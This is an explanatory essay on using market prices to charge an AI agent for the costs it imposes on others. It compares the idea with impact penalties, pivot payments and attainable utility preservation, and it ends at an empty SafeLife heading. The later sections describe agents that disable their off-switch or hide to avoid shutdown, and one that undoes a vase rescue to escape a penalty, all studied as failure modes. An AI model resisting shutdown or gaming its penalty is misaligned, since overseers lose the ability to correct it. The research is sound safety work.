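# Market prices as a measure of the cost an AI agent imposes on others

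## What does it mean to charge an agent for its impact on others?

A price charge is a proposed way to limit the side effects of an AI agent, a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. The agent is charged the market price of everything it uses. In economic theory, the price of a resource in a competitive market is close to what it was worth to the other people who wanted it, so an agent charged that price bears roughly the loss it causes them. AI safety researchers have mostly tried instead to measure how much an agent changes the world and penalise the change.

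Suppose a chemical company asks an agent to find a cheaper catalyst. The agent rents 2,000 hours of computing time to screen candidates, books a university laboratory for four days to test the best of them, and runs a furnace there that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. If computing costs 3 dollars an hour, the laboratory 2,000 dollars a day and electricity 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the bill is 15,000 dollars.

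The work cost other people whatever they had to do without. This is separate from what the company spent, because that money went to other people. During the four days the agent booked the laboratory, for example, a battery research group could not use it. Economists call the value of a resource in the best use given up its opportunity cost, and they usually measure it by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something. If the battery group had the best rival use and would have paid up to 1,900 dollars a day, the agent's booking cost others 7,600 dollars, before counting any payment to them. The invoice for the laboratory was 8,000 dollars. A competitive market tends to bring these two figures close together, but this depends on conditions that the example takes for granted.

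The bill may leave out other losses. The furnace may give off fumes, and the electricity and water may be underpriced. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that utilities keep water cheap so that all residents can afford it, which means a data centre pays less than the full social cost of the water it uses.

### Side effects and externalities

In reinforcement learning, designers give an agent a reward, a number that scores what happens, and the agent learns to act so that its total reward is high. It gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the task did not require. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract reward for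 breaking it, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage.

A more general remedy is an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's reward the more it changes the world relative to some baseline. Amodei and colleagues found faults in each of the obvious baselines. If the baseline is the initial state, the agent has a reason to resist every change, including those that other people make. Using the world as it would have been if the agent had stood still removes that problem, but standing still is not always harmless. For example, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The penalty also depends on how one describes the world, since a spinning fan can be described as constant or as always changing.

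"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising an agent's empowerment, which measures how much information the agent's possible actions carry about its future state. This measure doesn't account for how much people would mind what the agent can do. An agent that can press a button to cut the power to a million houses gets only one bit of empowerment from it, because it has two options, to press or not to press.

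Amodei and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects is "a proxy for the thing we really care about", which is avoiding negative externalities, so there is no need to avoid a side effect that everybody likes. An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction that its price does not include, such as smoke from a factory. Although they used this economic term, they did not propose prices. They suggested instead that agents might learn what other people want, and acknowledged that practical systems were a long way from a rich enough model of those wants. *Be Considerate* (2021) built on their remark by adding terms to the agent's reward for the future welfare and agency of others, with a setting for how much those terms weigh against the agent's own interests.

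In *Aligned with Whom?*, the economists Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever this does to other people. It has social alignment when it also takes account of the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep users engaged on a social network, and political polarisation rises. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment. Korinek and Balwit want externalities to be weighed properly against benefits rather than reduced to zero, since an AI system that creates a great deal of value while displacing some jobs may still be worth having.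 A charge in money suits this aim better than an impact penalty that treats every change as bad, because it lets the agent go ahead when the benefit exceeds the cost.

The chemical company already wants its agent to be economical, for the company's own sake. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, describes such an agent as minimising its computing cost for a given quality of output, with a term for the opportunity cost of time. These are all the system's own costs. Yet if market prices track what other people lose, an agent that saves its operator money also reduces the losses it imposes on others, so direct alignment brings some social alignment with it. The whole proposal depends on this overlap. Where a price leaves out a loss to others, an agent that only minimises its operator's costs has no reason to avoid that loss.

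### The proposal as a formula

Let *a* be a plan, *V*(*a*) the value of the finished task in money, *p*ₖ the market price of resource *k*, and *q*ₖ(*a*) the quantity of it that the plan uses. The agent picks the plan that maximises

*V*(*a*) − Σₖ *p*ₖ *q*ₖ(*a*)

where the sum runs over everything the agent uses. Suppose the catalyst found in four days is worth 40,000 dollars to the company, and that ten days in the laboratory would yield a slightly better one worth 42,000. An agent that looks only at the value of the task books ten days. Under the charge, the short plan scores 40,000 less 15,000, or 25,000. The long plan needs the same computing time but 20,000 dollars of laboratory time and 2,500 of electricity, so it scores 13,500. The agent books four days and leaves the other six to somebody else.

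The formula's baseline is implicit. Using none of a resource costs nothing, so the formula always compares against a world in which the resource stays on the market for others to buy. It does not measure the distance between states of the world.

A profit-maximising agent's behaviour can depend heavily on which things have a price. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) considers two oil refineries that sell fuel at 2 dollars a litre and pay market prices for their inputs, spending 1.80 dollars a litre on crude oil, chemicals, electricity, labour and distribution. When emissions are free, each refinery maximises its profit by running at its capacity of 100 million litres a day, and together they emit about 303,000 tons of greenhouse gas daily. When each ton emitted costs 190 dollars, the most profitable output falls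 to about 63 million litres at the cleaner refinery and 51 million at the other, and their joint emissions drop to under 29,000 tons. The 190 dollars came from an outside estimate of the damage, since no market had set a price for the gas.

### Paying the price or only counting it

Designers can require the agent or its operator to pay the charge, in which case the university receives 8,000 dollars for its laboratory. Alternatively, they can subtract 15,000 from the agent's reward, and nobody receives any money.

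An agent that weighs a dollar of payment and a unit of lost reward alike will choose the same plan whether it pays or has its reward reduced, but the two affect other people differently. Korinek and Balwit define an externality as an effect on others that they neither agreed to nor were compensated for, so renting a laboratory imposes none on its owner, who agreed to the booking and received the money. If the agent had occupied the laboratory without asking and had a matching amount deducted from its reward, it would have had the right incentive, but the university would still have been 8,000 dollars short. Even a real payment compensates only the seller. The battery group, which might have used the laboratory on those days, receives nothing either way.

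A charge can deter harm without anyone paying it. *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, describes a case where each person gains from driving, but everyone would be better off if nobody drove. A tax of 99 on each driver, equal to the cost that person's driving imposes on the others, makes it rational not to drive, so nobody drives and nobody pays the tax.

A real payment, unlike a deduction, also limits an agent to what it can fund. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes simulated agents that hold a balance, pay a fixed cost out of it for each call to a model and another for each day, earn credit for accepted tasks, and drop out when the balance reaches zero. This comes close to the "budget" of impact that Amodei and colleagues mentioned as an alternative to a penalty. A deduction sets no such limit, so an agent whose task carries an enormous reward will accept an enormous deduction.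 If *V*(*a*) overstates the value of the task, the formula can therefore permit real damage even when the prices are correct.

### Why the idea attracts, and who has proposed it

Market prices are appealing largely because the information already exists. Prices for computing time, electricity and laboratory space are public or available on request. The designer of the box-moving robot had to foresee the vase, but a charge based on prices would apply the market price of a vase, a wall or a socket whether or not anyone had thought of it beforehand. Prices also supply the weights that empowerment lacks, so an agent that had to buy up the electricity of a million houses would face a correspondingly large bill. The textbook section identifies computing the cost to others as a major problem with its tax, because the harm may occur far away or many years later. For goods that people trade, market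 prices already supply at least part of that calculation.

Charging an agent at market prices means no one has to list in advance what it must not damage, but the quantities in the formula still have to come from some record of what it used or broke. Renting a laboratory generates an invoice that can serve as this record. If the agent knocks over a vase in an empty room, there is no invoice, so someone has to notice the damage.

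The closest published scheme to this proposal is one that Ng and colleagues built for groups of learning agents, as a partial answer to the open problem of measuring social harm among powerful AI agents. It charges each agent a pivot payment, equal to what the others would have had without that agent minus what they have with it, and subtracts the payment from the agent's reward. In their example, only one of two agents can enter a tunnel to reach a treasure worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. The first goes in and is charged 90, exactly what the second has lost. For a single item, this is the price in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the pivot payment and the market price have a common basis. However, the pivot payment requires far more information. Each agent must submit a value for every action open to the group at every step, whereas a price charge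 needs only a price list and a meter. The pivot payment also compensates no one, because it goes to the mechanism that runs the scheme and not to the agent left outside the tunnel.

Other work applies economic ideas without basing the charge on what buyers and sellers pay. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats one learning agent's unaccounted-for impact on others as an externality and has the system learn a Pigouvian tax, a tax on activities that harm outsiders. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) imposes costs on the modules inside a single AI system, such as a set cost for fabricating information.

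The closest comparison in AI safety is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. When the agent uses up a resource, that resource is no longer available for those goals, which resembles opportunity cost. Searches found no source that explicitly links market prices to AUP, so the comparison has to be assembled from two literatures that seldom cite each other. Ng and colleagues, for example, cite nothing by Alexander Turner, who introduced AUP. Turner's post *Towards a New Impact Measure* does mention "opportunity cost-incurring actions", by which he means actions that shrink the range of outcomes the agent can still reach. This concerns the agent's own options and is not evidence that he thinks market prices measure the same thing.

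## When does a market price equal the cost to everyone else?

Suppose three hours of computing time are for sale and four buyers want one hour each, for which they would pay at most 9, 7, 4 and 2 dollars. The buyers at 9, 7 and 4 get the hours, which are worth 20 dollars to them in total. If an agent that values an hour at 10 dollars also enters the market, it takes one hour and the buyers at 9 and 7 get the other two, which are worth 16 dollars to them in total. The agent has cost the others 4 dollars, which is what an hour was worth to the buyer it displaced.

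A price clears the market when buyers want exactly as many hours as are available. With the agent present, four buyers want an hour at 3 dollars, one more than the market can supply, and only two want one at 8 dollars. Any price from 4 to 7 dollars clears the market, provided that a buyer whose limit equals the price may either buy or not. The lowest clearing price, 4 dollars, equals the cost to others, so an agent that pays 7 dollars pays 3 dollars more than the others have lost.

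Before the agent arrived, any price from 2 to 4 would have cleared the market, so its arrival may also have raised the price of computing for the buyers at 9 and 7. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that occurs only through changes in the prices they pay or receive. The 4 dollar figure excludes it because the seller gains whatever those buyers lose.

The laboratory in the catalyst example follows the same pattern. The battery group made the highest losing offer, so that offer was the lowest price at which two groups would not have competed for the same days. The university charged slightly more than that.

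### The general case

Let *e* be the stock of every resource that people other than the agent could use, and let *V*(*e*), with a stock rather than a plan in the brackets, be the most value they could get from it by sharing it out as well as possible. If the agent takes a bundle *z*, the cost to others is

*C*(*z*) = *V*(*e*) − *V*(*e* − *z*)

Calculating this directly would require everybody's valuations. Prices offer a way round, because each buyer has already compared the available bundles. Suppose the prices *p* clear the market among the others, and person *i*, who values a bundle *x* at *u*ᵢ(*x*), buys *x*ᵢ. This person could have bought any other bundle *y*ᵢ at the same prices and chose not to, so

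*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *p*·*x*ᵢ ≥ *u*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) − *p*·*y*ᵢ

where *p*·*x* means price times quantity, added up over all resources. Now add the inequality up over everyone. The purchases *x*ᵢ together use up the stock *e*, apart from anything so plentiful that its price is zero. The bundles *y*ᵢ can be any way of sharing out some other stock *e*′, including the best one. The result is

*V*(*e*′) ≤ *V*(*e*) + *p*·(*e*′ − *e*)

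If *e*′ = *e*, the same sum shows that no other way of sharing the stock is worth more in total than the market's. This is the first welfare theorem for the case where people measure value in money. Makowski and Ostroy (1992) give the more general version in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, where a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

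If *e*′ is what remains after the agent has taken its bundle, the inequality becomes *C*(*z*) ≥ *p*·*z*. One can also run the argument the other way round, starting from the prices *p*′ that clear the market once the bundle is gone. That gives *C*(*z*) ≤ *p*′·*z*, and so

*p*·*z* ≤ *C*(*z*) ≤ *p*′·*z*

The bundle's value at the prices before the purchase is a lower limit on the cost to others, and its value at the prices after the purchase is an upper limit. A designer who would rather overcharge an agent than undercharge it should therefore use the later prices. If the purchase doesn't change prices, the two limits are equal, and the charge equals the cost to others.

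This argument holds whatever people do with the resources. *Competitive Appropriation with Special Reference to Know-how* (Makowski and Ostroy, 2013) gives the example of a household that buys food to cook meals. Sellers don't know the household's recipes or how well it cooks, but the amount it will pay for more food already reflects both.

### How large the error is

When *V* is smooth, so that adding or removing a tiny amount of a resource changes total value at the same rate, only one list of prices satisfies the inequality. It is the gradient of *V*, the list of rates at which the others' total value would rise with a little more of each resource. Each price is then a shadow price, the gain in total value from having one more unit. Makowski and Ostroy describe prices of this kind as reflecting the social value of the last infinitesimal unit. Expanding *V* around *e* gives

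*C*(*z*) = *p*·*z* − ½ *z*·*Hz* + smaller terms

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *V* and records how each price would change if the stock of each resource grew. When further units are worth less and less, the term −½ *z*·*Hz* is positive or zero, so the old prices understate the cost. For a single resource this term is half the price rise multiplied by the quantity taken.

The agent in the catalyst example rents 2,000 hours of computing at 3 dollars an hour. Suppose the market supplies a million hours over the same period, and losing 1 percent of them would raise the price by 2 percent. The agent takes 0.2 percent of the hours, which raises the price by 0.4 percent, or 1.2 cents. The gap between the agent's 6,000 dollar bill and the cost to everyone else is half of that increase times 2,000 hours, or 12 dollars.

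The correction is this small because the market is large relative to the purchase and because people can easily switch to something else. In a market with *n* times the stock and *n* times as many buyers of every kind, each entry of *H* is *n* times smaller, and so is the correction for the same purchase. If most people who rent computing time could run their jobs next week, or on different machines, for almost the same benefit, the price barely moves. The correction grows with the square of the purchase, so an agent that rents twice as much computing time causes four times the error.

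So far the stock of machines has been fixed, but a higher price may also bring more machines into use. Some of the agent's hours then come from new production, and other people lose what the extra electricity and labour would have produced elsewhere. The argument still holds if the markets for those inputs are competitive too. Makowski and Ostroy point out that a firm's costs in such markets measure the opportunity cost of the resources it employs; its wage bill, for example, equals what its workers could have produced in other jobs. The inequalities stay the same when producers are counted among "the others", with their costs as negative value, and the price rises less because supply responds.

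### What the derivation takes for granted

Quiggin (2015) illustrates the reasoning with an example in *Competitive equilibrium (excerpt from Economics in Two Lessons)*. Someone who owns a jacket can sell it at the market price, buy tickets with the proceeds and have money left over. Anyone who prefers the tickets will make that trade, so people don't keep things that are worth less to them than the market price. This holds only if there is a market for both things, one sale does not shift the price, people choose well and the trade affects nobody else.

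The derivation holds only if everyone, including sellers, treats prices as beyond their control. Makowski and Ostroy complain that the standard theory assumes this behaviour without explaining it. Economists who justify it usually point to markets with many buyers and sellers of a standardised product. The market for computing hours comes fairly close to this, but the market for university laboratories that have a furnace and are free in a particular week does not.

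When a seller has market power, the price can be far above the cost to others. Suppose one company owns all the computing time, has five hours rather than three, and loses nothing by leaving some idle. If it must charge the original four buyers a single price, it earns most by selling two hours at 7 dollars, since selling a third would mean cutting the price to 4 dollars for everyone. When the agent arrives, the company earns most by selling three hours at 7 dollars. The agent pays 7 dollars, but the cost to others is zero, because the buyers at 9 and 7 dollars still get their hours and the other two still go without. A charge of 7 dollars could deter an agent from using a machine that would otherwise sit idle.

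There must also be a market for every effect the agent has on others. If the agent's furnace gives off fumes and there is no market for them, the others' total value depends on the air as well as on *e*, and *p*·*z* omits the harm from the fumes, however competitive the other markets are.

Adding up people's values in dollars assumes that their preferences are quasilinear, meaning that what someone would pay for a resource does not depend on how much money she has. If this assumption fails, the person who most needs an hour of the resource may be among the lowest bidders, and Makowski and Ostroy's general version of the welfare theorem guarantees only Pareto efficiency, which is compatible with very unequal incomes.

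The agent itself has to be small, because a price reflects the value of the last unit, not of the whole quantity. Makowski and Ostroy give the example of a worker who supplies so much labour that each further hour adds noticeably less to the firm's output. If the hourly wage equals the product of the last hour, this worker earns less than the total product of all the hours. For instance, if three hours add $10, $8 and $6 of output, a wage of $6 an hour pays the worker $18, but the firm would lose $24 of output if the worker left. An agent that removed all three hours of labour from the firm would likewise do $24 of damage and pay $18 at the old wage.

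Multiplying a unit price by a quantity can give the wrong cost, even for a small purchase, if part of the cost is fixed. Makowski and Ostroy give the example of business cards, where the printer sets the customer's name once and can then print any number of cards at a constant cost each. If typesetting costs 20 dollars and each card 5 cents, the first hundred cards cost 25 dollars and the next hundred only 5, so no single price per card fits both. A competitive printer would offer a schedule with quantity discounts, and the charge would have to use that schedule. Preparing a laboratory for a new experiment probably has a similar cost structure.

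### Resources that come in whole units

Laboratories are rented by the day and some machines are available only whole, so there may be no infinitesimal last unit and no gradient. Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, worked out what prices mean when goods are indivisible. They assume that buyers have quasilinear preferences, have enough money to pay for anything they want, and satisfy a condition called gross substitutes, which means that if the prices of some objects rise, a buyer still wants the objects she had chosen whose prices have not changed. A buyer who wants only one object always meets this condition.

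Under these assumptions, clearing prices exist. One list of clearing prices gives every object its lowest clearing price, and another gives every object its highest. Gul and Stacchetti prove that both are shadow prices. An object's lowest price is the amount by which total value, including the agent's own, would rise if there were a second copy of it, and its highest is the amount by which total value would fall if the object disappeared. In the market with three hours, a fourth would go to the buyer at 4 dollars, and losing one would leave the buyer at 7 dollars without any, so the clearing price can be anywhere from 4 to 7 dollars.

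The cost to others *C*(*z*) is the pivot payment that Ng and colleagues charged their learning agents, simplified to a single allocation instead of a sequence of actions. Gul and Stacchetti prove that a buyer's pivot payment never exceeds the price of its bundle at the lowest clearing prices, which is the upper limit *p*′·*z* again. This limit holds even without gross substitutes, as long as clearing prices exist. They credit Herman Leonard with showing that the payment equals the limit when nobody wants more than one object, which is why both came to 4 dollars in the example above.

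When buyers want several objects, a buyer can pay more than the cost he imposes on everyone else. Gul and Stacchetti give an example with three identical objects and two buyers who have the same tastes. One object is worth 10 to a buyer, two are worth 18 and three are worth 20. Total value is highest when one buyer has two objects and the other has one, and the only clearing price is 8, the value of a second object to either of them. The buyer with one object pays 8 but costs the other buyer only 2, the value of a third object to her. The price can't fall below 8 because he would then want a second object too. The buyer with two objects pays 16 and costs the other 10.

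An agent could be in the same position. If few others want a resource and the agent wants more of it than it gets, the agent's own demand sets the price, and the agent is charged more than others have lost.

Gul and Stacchetti then make identical copies of the whole economy, both buyers and objects, and prove that the gap disappears. With *m* objects in the original economy, *m* + 1 copies are always enough. Two are enough in their example, which then has six objects and four buyers. If one of the buyers with a single object were absent, the other three would have two objects each, worth 54 in total. When he is present, they share five objects worth 46, so he now costs them 8, which equals the price.

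The result is strong because the equality is exact in a market of finite size. But it concerns the lowest clearing prices, and copying an economy doesn't narrow the range of clearing prices. A market with six hours and two of each buyer, including the agent, still clears at any price from 4 to 7 dollars, and an agent that pays 7 still pays 3 dollars too much. A greater variety of buyers does narrow the range. If someone willing to pay 6 dollars joined the original market, the range would shrink to between 6 and 7 dollars, and the cost to others would rise to 6. A large market is therefore a good sign mainly because large markets tend to contain people with many different valuations.

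Clearing prices may not exist when resources are useful only in combination. Suppose one research group would pay 10 dollars for a furnace and a laboratory together but nothing for either alone. A second group would pay 7 dollars for either one but does not need both. If the pair costs less than 10 dollars, the first group wants both, and the second wants the cheaper one, which costs less than 5. If the pair costs 10 dollars or more, either both groups still want the same item or an item with a positive price goes unsold. Gul and Stacchetti prove more generally that for any buyer who violates gross substitutes, there are other buyers, each wanting a single object, such that no prices clear the market.

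The cost to others is still well defined in that example. An agent that took the furnace would reduce the others' total from 10 to 7, a cost of 3, but there would be no clearing price to measure it by. This limitation matters because an agent's inputs are often useful only together. The catalyst agent's laboratory booking, for example, would be of little use without the computing time it needs to work out which candidates to test.

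### The no-surplus condition

If the agent in the three-hour market pays the lowest clearing price, 4 dollars, the others end up with that cash plus computing worth 16 dollars. Their total of 20 dollars is the same as they would have had without the agent. If the agent pays 6 dollars, they end up with 22 dollars, so its presence leaves them 2 dollars better off.

Ostroy (1978), in *The No-Surplus Condition as a Characterization of Perfectly Competitive Equilibrium*, used the absence of such a surplus to define perfect competition. The condition is that each trader leaves all the others, taken together, just as well off as they would be without that trader. For an agent that buys *z* at prices *p* it reads

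*V*(*e* − *z*) + *p*·*z* = *V*(*e*)

which is the same as *p*·*z* = *C*(*z*). A price charge therefore equals the cost to others exactly when the agent satisfies the no-surplus condition.

Makowski and Ostroy explain the condition in terms of bargaining power. A trader has none only if the people who trade with him have perfect substitutes for him. If they would be worse off without him, he could have held out for better terms. The charge is therefore exact only if the seller has another buyer willing to pay practically the same price. The university nearly met this condition because it could have turned to the battery group, but a laboratory that nobody else wanted that week would not.

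Ordinary price-taking is a weaker requirement. If two people exchange goods and both treat the price as fixed, the outcome will be efficient, but either could shift the price by asking for a different quantity. Makowski and Ostroy trace the difference to the economist Oskar Lange, who proposed in 1938 that a planning board should set prices for state firms. Lange knew that managers of large firms would influence prices through their decisions, so he wanted the board to impose an accounting rule that managers treat prices as given.

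If an agent's reward subtracts a charge based on listed prices, the agent treats those prices as fixed. When the prices clear the market, an agent deciding whether to use a little more of something weighs its own benefit against the cost to everyone else. The total charge may still be wrong, however. An agent deciding whether to take on an all-or-nothing task compares the whole benefit with the whole charge, so it may decline a task worth more than the loss it would cause. Setting the prices is also difficult without a real market. Makowski and Ostroy objected that Lange's scheme, in which a board sets prices, gave people no reason to supply the honest information the board would need. A designer who sets prices for an agent without a real market has the same problem.

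### Prices and pivot payments

A pivot payment gives an agent the right incentive whatever its size. If the agent values its bundle at *u*(*z*) and the charge is *C*(*z*), it is left with

*u*(*z*) − *C*(*z*) = [*u*(*z*) + *V*(*e* − *z*)] − *V*(*e*)

The bracket contains the total value to everyone, including the agent, and *V*(*e*) does not depend on the agent's choice. The agent therefore does best for itself by choosing whatever maximizes that total. Makowski and Ostroy describe an entrepreneur who can develop only one of two products. If she received the full social benefit of whichever she chose, she would pick the more valuable one without being told to.

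Economists developed pivot payments for situations where markets work badly, such as those with monopolies or public goods. Makowski and Ostroy (1987), in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms and perfect competition*, found that these payments have the same basis as a competitive market. Both give each participant his marginal product, the amount by which his presence raises total value. Other economists had already shown that any efficient scheme that gives people no reason to lie about their valuations must do this, apart from a lump sum. Makowski and Ostroy added that the perfectly competitive market is the only such scheme that also balances its budget and leaves nobody worse off for taking part. Outside perfect competition, a scheme must give up at least one of these properties, often the balanced budget.

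Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2022) give an example with two people in *When Walras meets Vickrey*. Leon owns a book worth $5 to him and $3 to William. William owns a stamp collection worth $2 to him and $7 to Leon. Neither gets any extra value from a second object, so they should swap. The swap gives William a book worth $3 to him in place of stamps worth $2, so Leon's participation benefits William by $1, and Leon receives a pivot payment of $1. By the same reasoning, William receives $2. Someone else has to provide the total of $3. Market prices would leave no shortfall, since each would receive whatever the other paid, but no single pair of prices gives both of them their full contribution.

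The comparison also extends to an agent that supplies resources as well as using them, perhaps by renting out its idle machines. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that if every trader owns at most one object and wants at most one, a trader's pivot payment equals the best net price it could get at any clearing prices. With several objects, the pivot payment is at least as good for the trader as that price. An agent that buys and sells at market prices therefore never receives more credit, or pays less, than its effect on others justifies.

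If the charge is only a deduction from the agent's reward, the budget matters less, so a designer could in principle deduct the pivot payment itself, even for a large agent. Outside a competitive market, though, the only way to learn *V* may be to ask people what things are worth to them.

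## How does attainable utility preservation measure lost options?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures an action's impact by how much the action changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it for cases where people have given an agent the wrong reward and will correct it once they notice. They can redirect a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but if it breaks an expensive machine on the way, correcting its reward will not undo the damage. The agent should therefore stay able to achieve the correct goal, even though nobody has yet told it what that goal is.

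### The penalty

AUP relies on Q-values, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. An action's Q-value for some goal is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then pursues the goal as well as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

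The designer supplies the agent's main reward *R* and a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include the correct one. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the Q-value of action *a* in situation *s* for auxiliary goal *i*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

and the agent learns from the reward

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

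The scale is usually Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), the total the agent could attain across the auxiliary goals after a step of doing nothing. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and the scale, so the units don't matter. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong *R* might be.

Suppose a laboratory robot gets a reward of 1 the first time it lights a furnace, and there is a glass flask inside. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the furnace is lit, and another gives a reward of 1 for each step the flask is intact. If the robot does nothing now, it can still light the furnace at the next step, so the furnace goal is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. The flask goal is worth 10, because a robot pursuing only that goal would never light the furnace. If the robot lights the furnace immediately, the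 furnace goal is worth 10 and the flask goal is worth 0. The penalty is |10 − 9| + |0 − 10| = 11 and the scale is 9 + 10 = 19. With λ at 0.67, the deduction is 0.67 × 11/19, or 0.39, which leaves the robot with a reward of 0.61.

The robot could instead spend a step taking the flask out, which changes neither Q-value and so incurs no penalty. Lighting the furnace afterwards changes only the Q-value for the furnace goal, by 1, so the penalty is 0.035 and the reward falls from 1 to 0.965. Because that reward arrives a step later, it is discounted by a factor of 0.9, and the plan is worth about 0.87. Without the penalty, the robot would light the furnace at once, because a reward is worth more now than a step later. With the penalty, it saves the flask, even though its main reward does not depend on the flask.

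### Losses and gains

Turner's opportunity cost-incurring actions, such as turning the planet into paperclips, leave an agent less able to pursue other goals. A second kind of action, such as adopting a much more powerful planning algorithm, makes the agent better at almost any goal. AUP penalises both because it adds up the absolute changes in the agent's ability to achieve each goal in an auxiliary set. Turner also proved that if this set contains every computable goal, an agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other. With that set, AUP gives every useful action some penalty.

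Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for becoming more capable as well as less capable, even though people would be glad if it got better at the correct goal. Turner and colleagues justify this with the case of an agent that expects people to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal, but if it hides in the factory, its Q-values stay high. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding, whereas a penalty on absolute change would be large. The penalty on absolute change also discourages the agent from shutting itself down when nobody was going to switch it off.

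### Comparing each step with inaction

Amodei and colleagues noted that penalizing an agent for differences from the starting state gives it a reason to resist every change. Penalizing it for differences from a world in which it never acted can give it a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it. The vase is broken in the world where the robot never acted, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase survives. It can avoid this by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

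At every step, AUP compares acting with doing nothing from the agent's current situation, so doing nothing is never penalized. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot is penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to undo it. If people respond to something the agent did, the next comparison starts with their response already in place, and the agent has no reason to reverse it.

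A comparison that looks only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. Suppose the single auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step the agent is switched on, and people will switch it off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is 1 for any γ. But with γ at 0.996, the value used in the experiments, staying on is worth 250 more than being off. An agent with a model of its environment can avoid this error by simulating both options for several steps, taking no action after the first step, and comparing what it could then attain.

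### Why the agent's options might stand in for ours

Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that needs something it could have made. Such damage probably hinders the correct goal too, whatever that goal is. An agent that keeps many arbitrary goals attainable is therefore likely to keep the correct one attainable. Turner (2022) calls this a hope in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* and acknowledges that he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

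The argument depends on an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rising and falling together. This is plausible for paint and machinery, but less so for things that matter to only a few goals. If an agent burns a family's only photograph of a grandparent, its ability to achieve randomly chosen goals may hardly change. The agent also has to estimate its Q-values accurately, since it can't preserve an option that its estimates leave out.

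Attainable utility preservation measures the agent's own ability to achieve goals. This is the right measure in the situation that Turner and colleagues formalised, where the agent itself will pursue the correct goal once the designers have supplied it. Often, however, people will want to do things for themselves, and the argument then also assumes that the agent's ability to achieve goals is a good guide to theirs. Turner adopted this as an approximation because calculating what humanity could attain would be very complicated. It is weakest where the agent can do things that people cannot.

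### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. In four of them, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. Each of these rooms had a different possible side effect: pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, bumping into a pacing person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, or stopping a pallet that was moving towards someone. In the fifth, the agent earned 1 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the side effect was putting the vase back on the belt. Causing the side effect subtracted 2 from a performance score that the agent never saw. The auxiliary goals were random, and there were usually 30 at a time.

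The researchers also changed one design choice at a time. They included relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent only for losing access to states of the world, compared with a world in which the agent never acted.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with a model of the environment | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
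| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures match the reasoning behind the design. The agent with the never-acted baseline put the vase back on the belt, and the agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The results therefore support the choice of baseline and the penalty on gains more than they support the use of random goals.

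The strongest evidence for using random goals is that the agent needed only five. If abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". But the tests provide little evidence about whether the agent's abilities are a good guide to other people's, because nobody else in these rooms had a task to complete.

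The weight λ has a natural upper limit of 1 here. Reaching the goal square ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. A designer can therefore start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful.

### SafeLife

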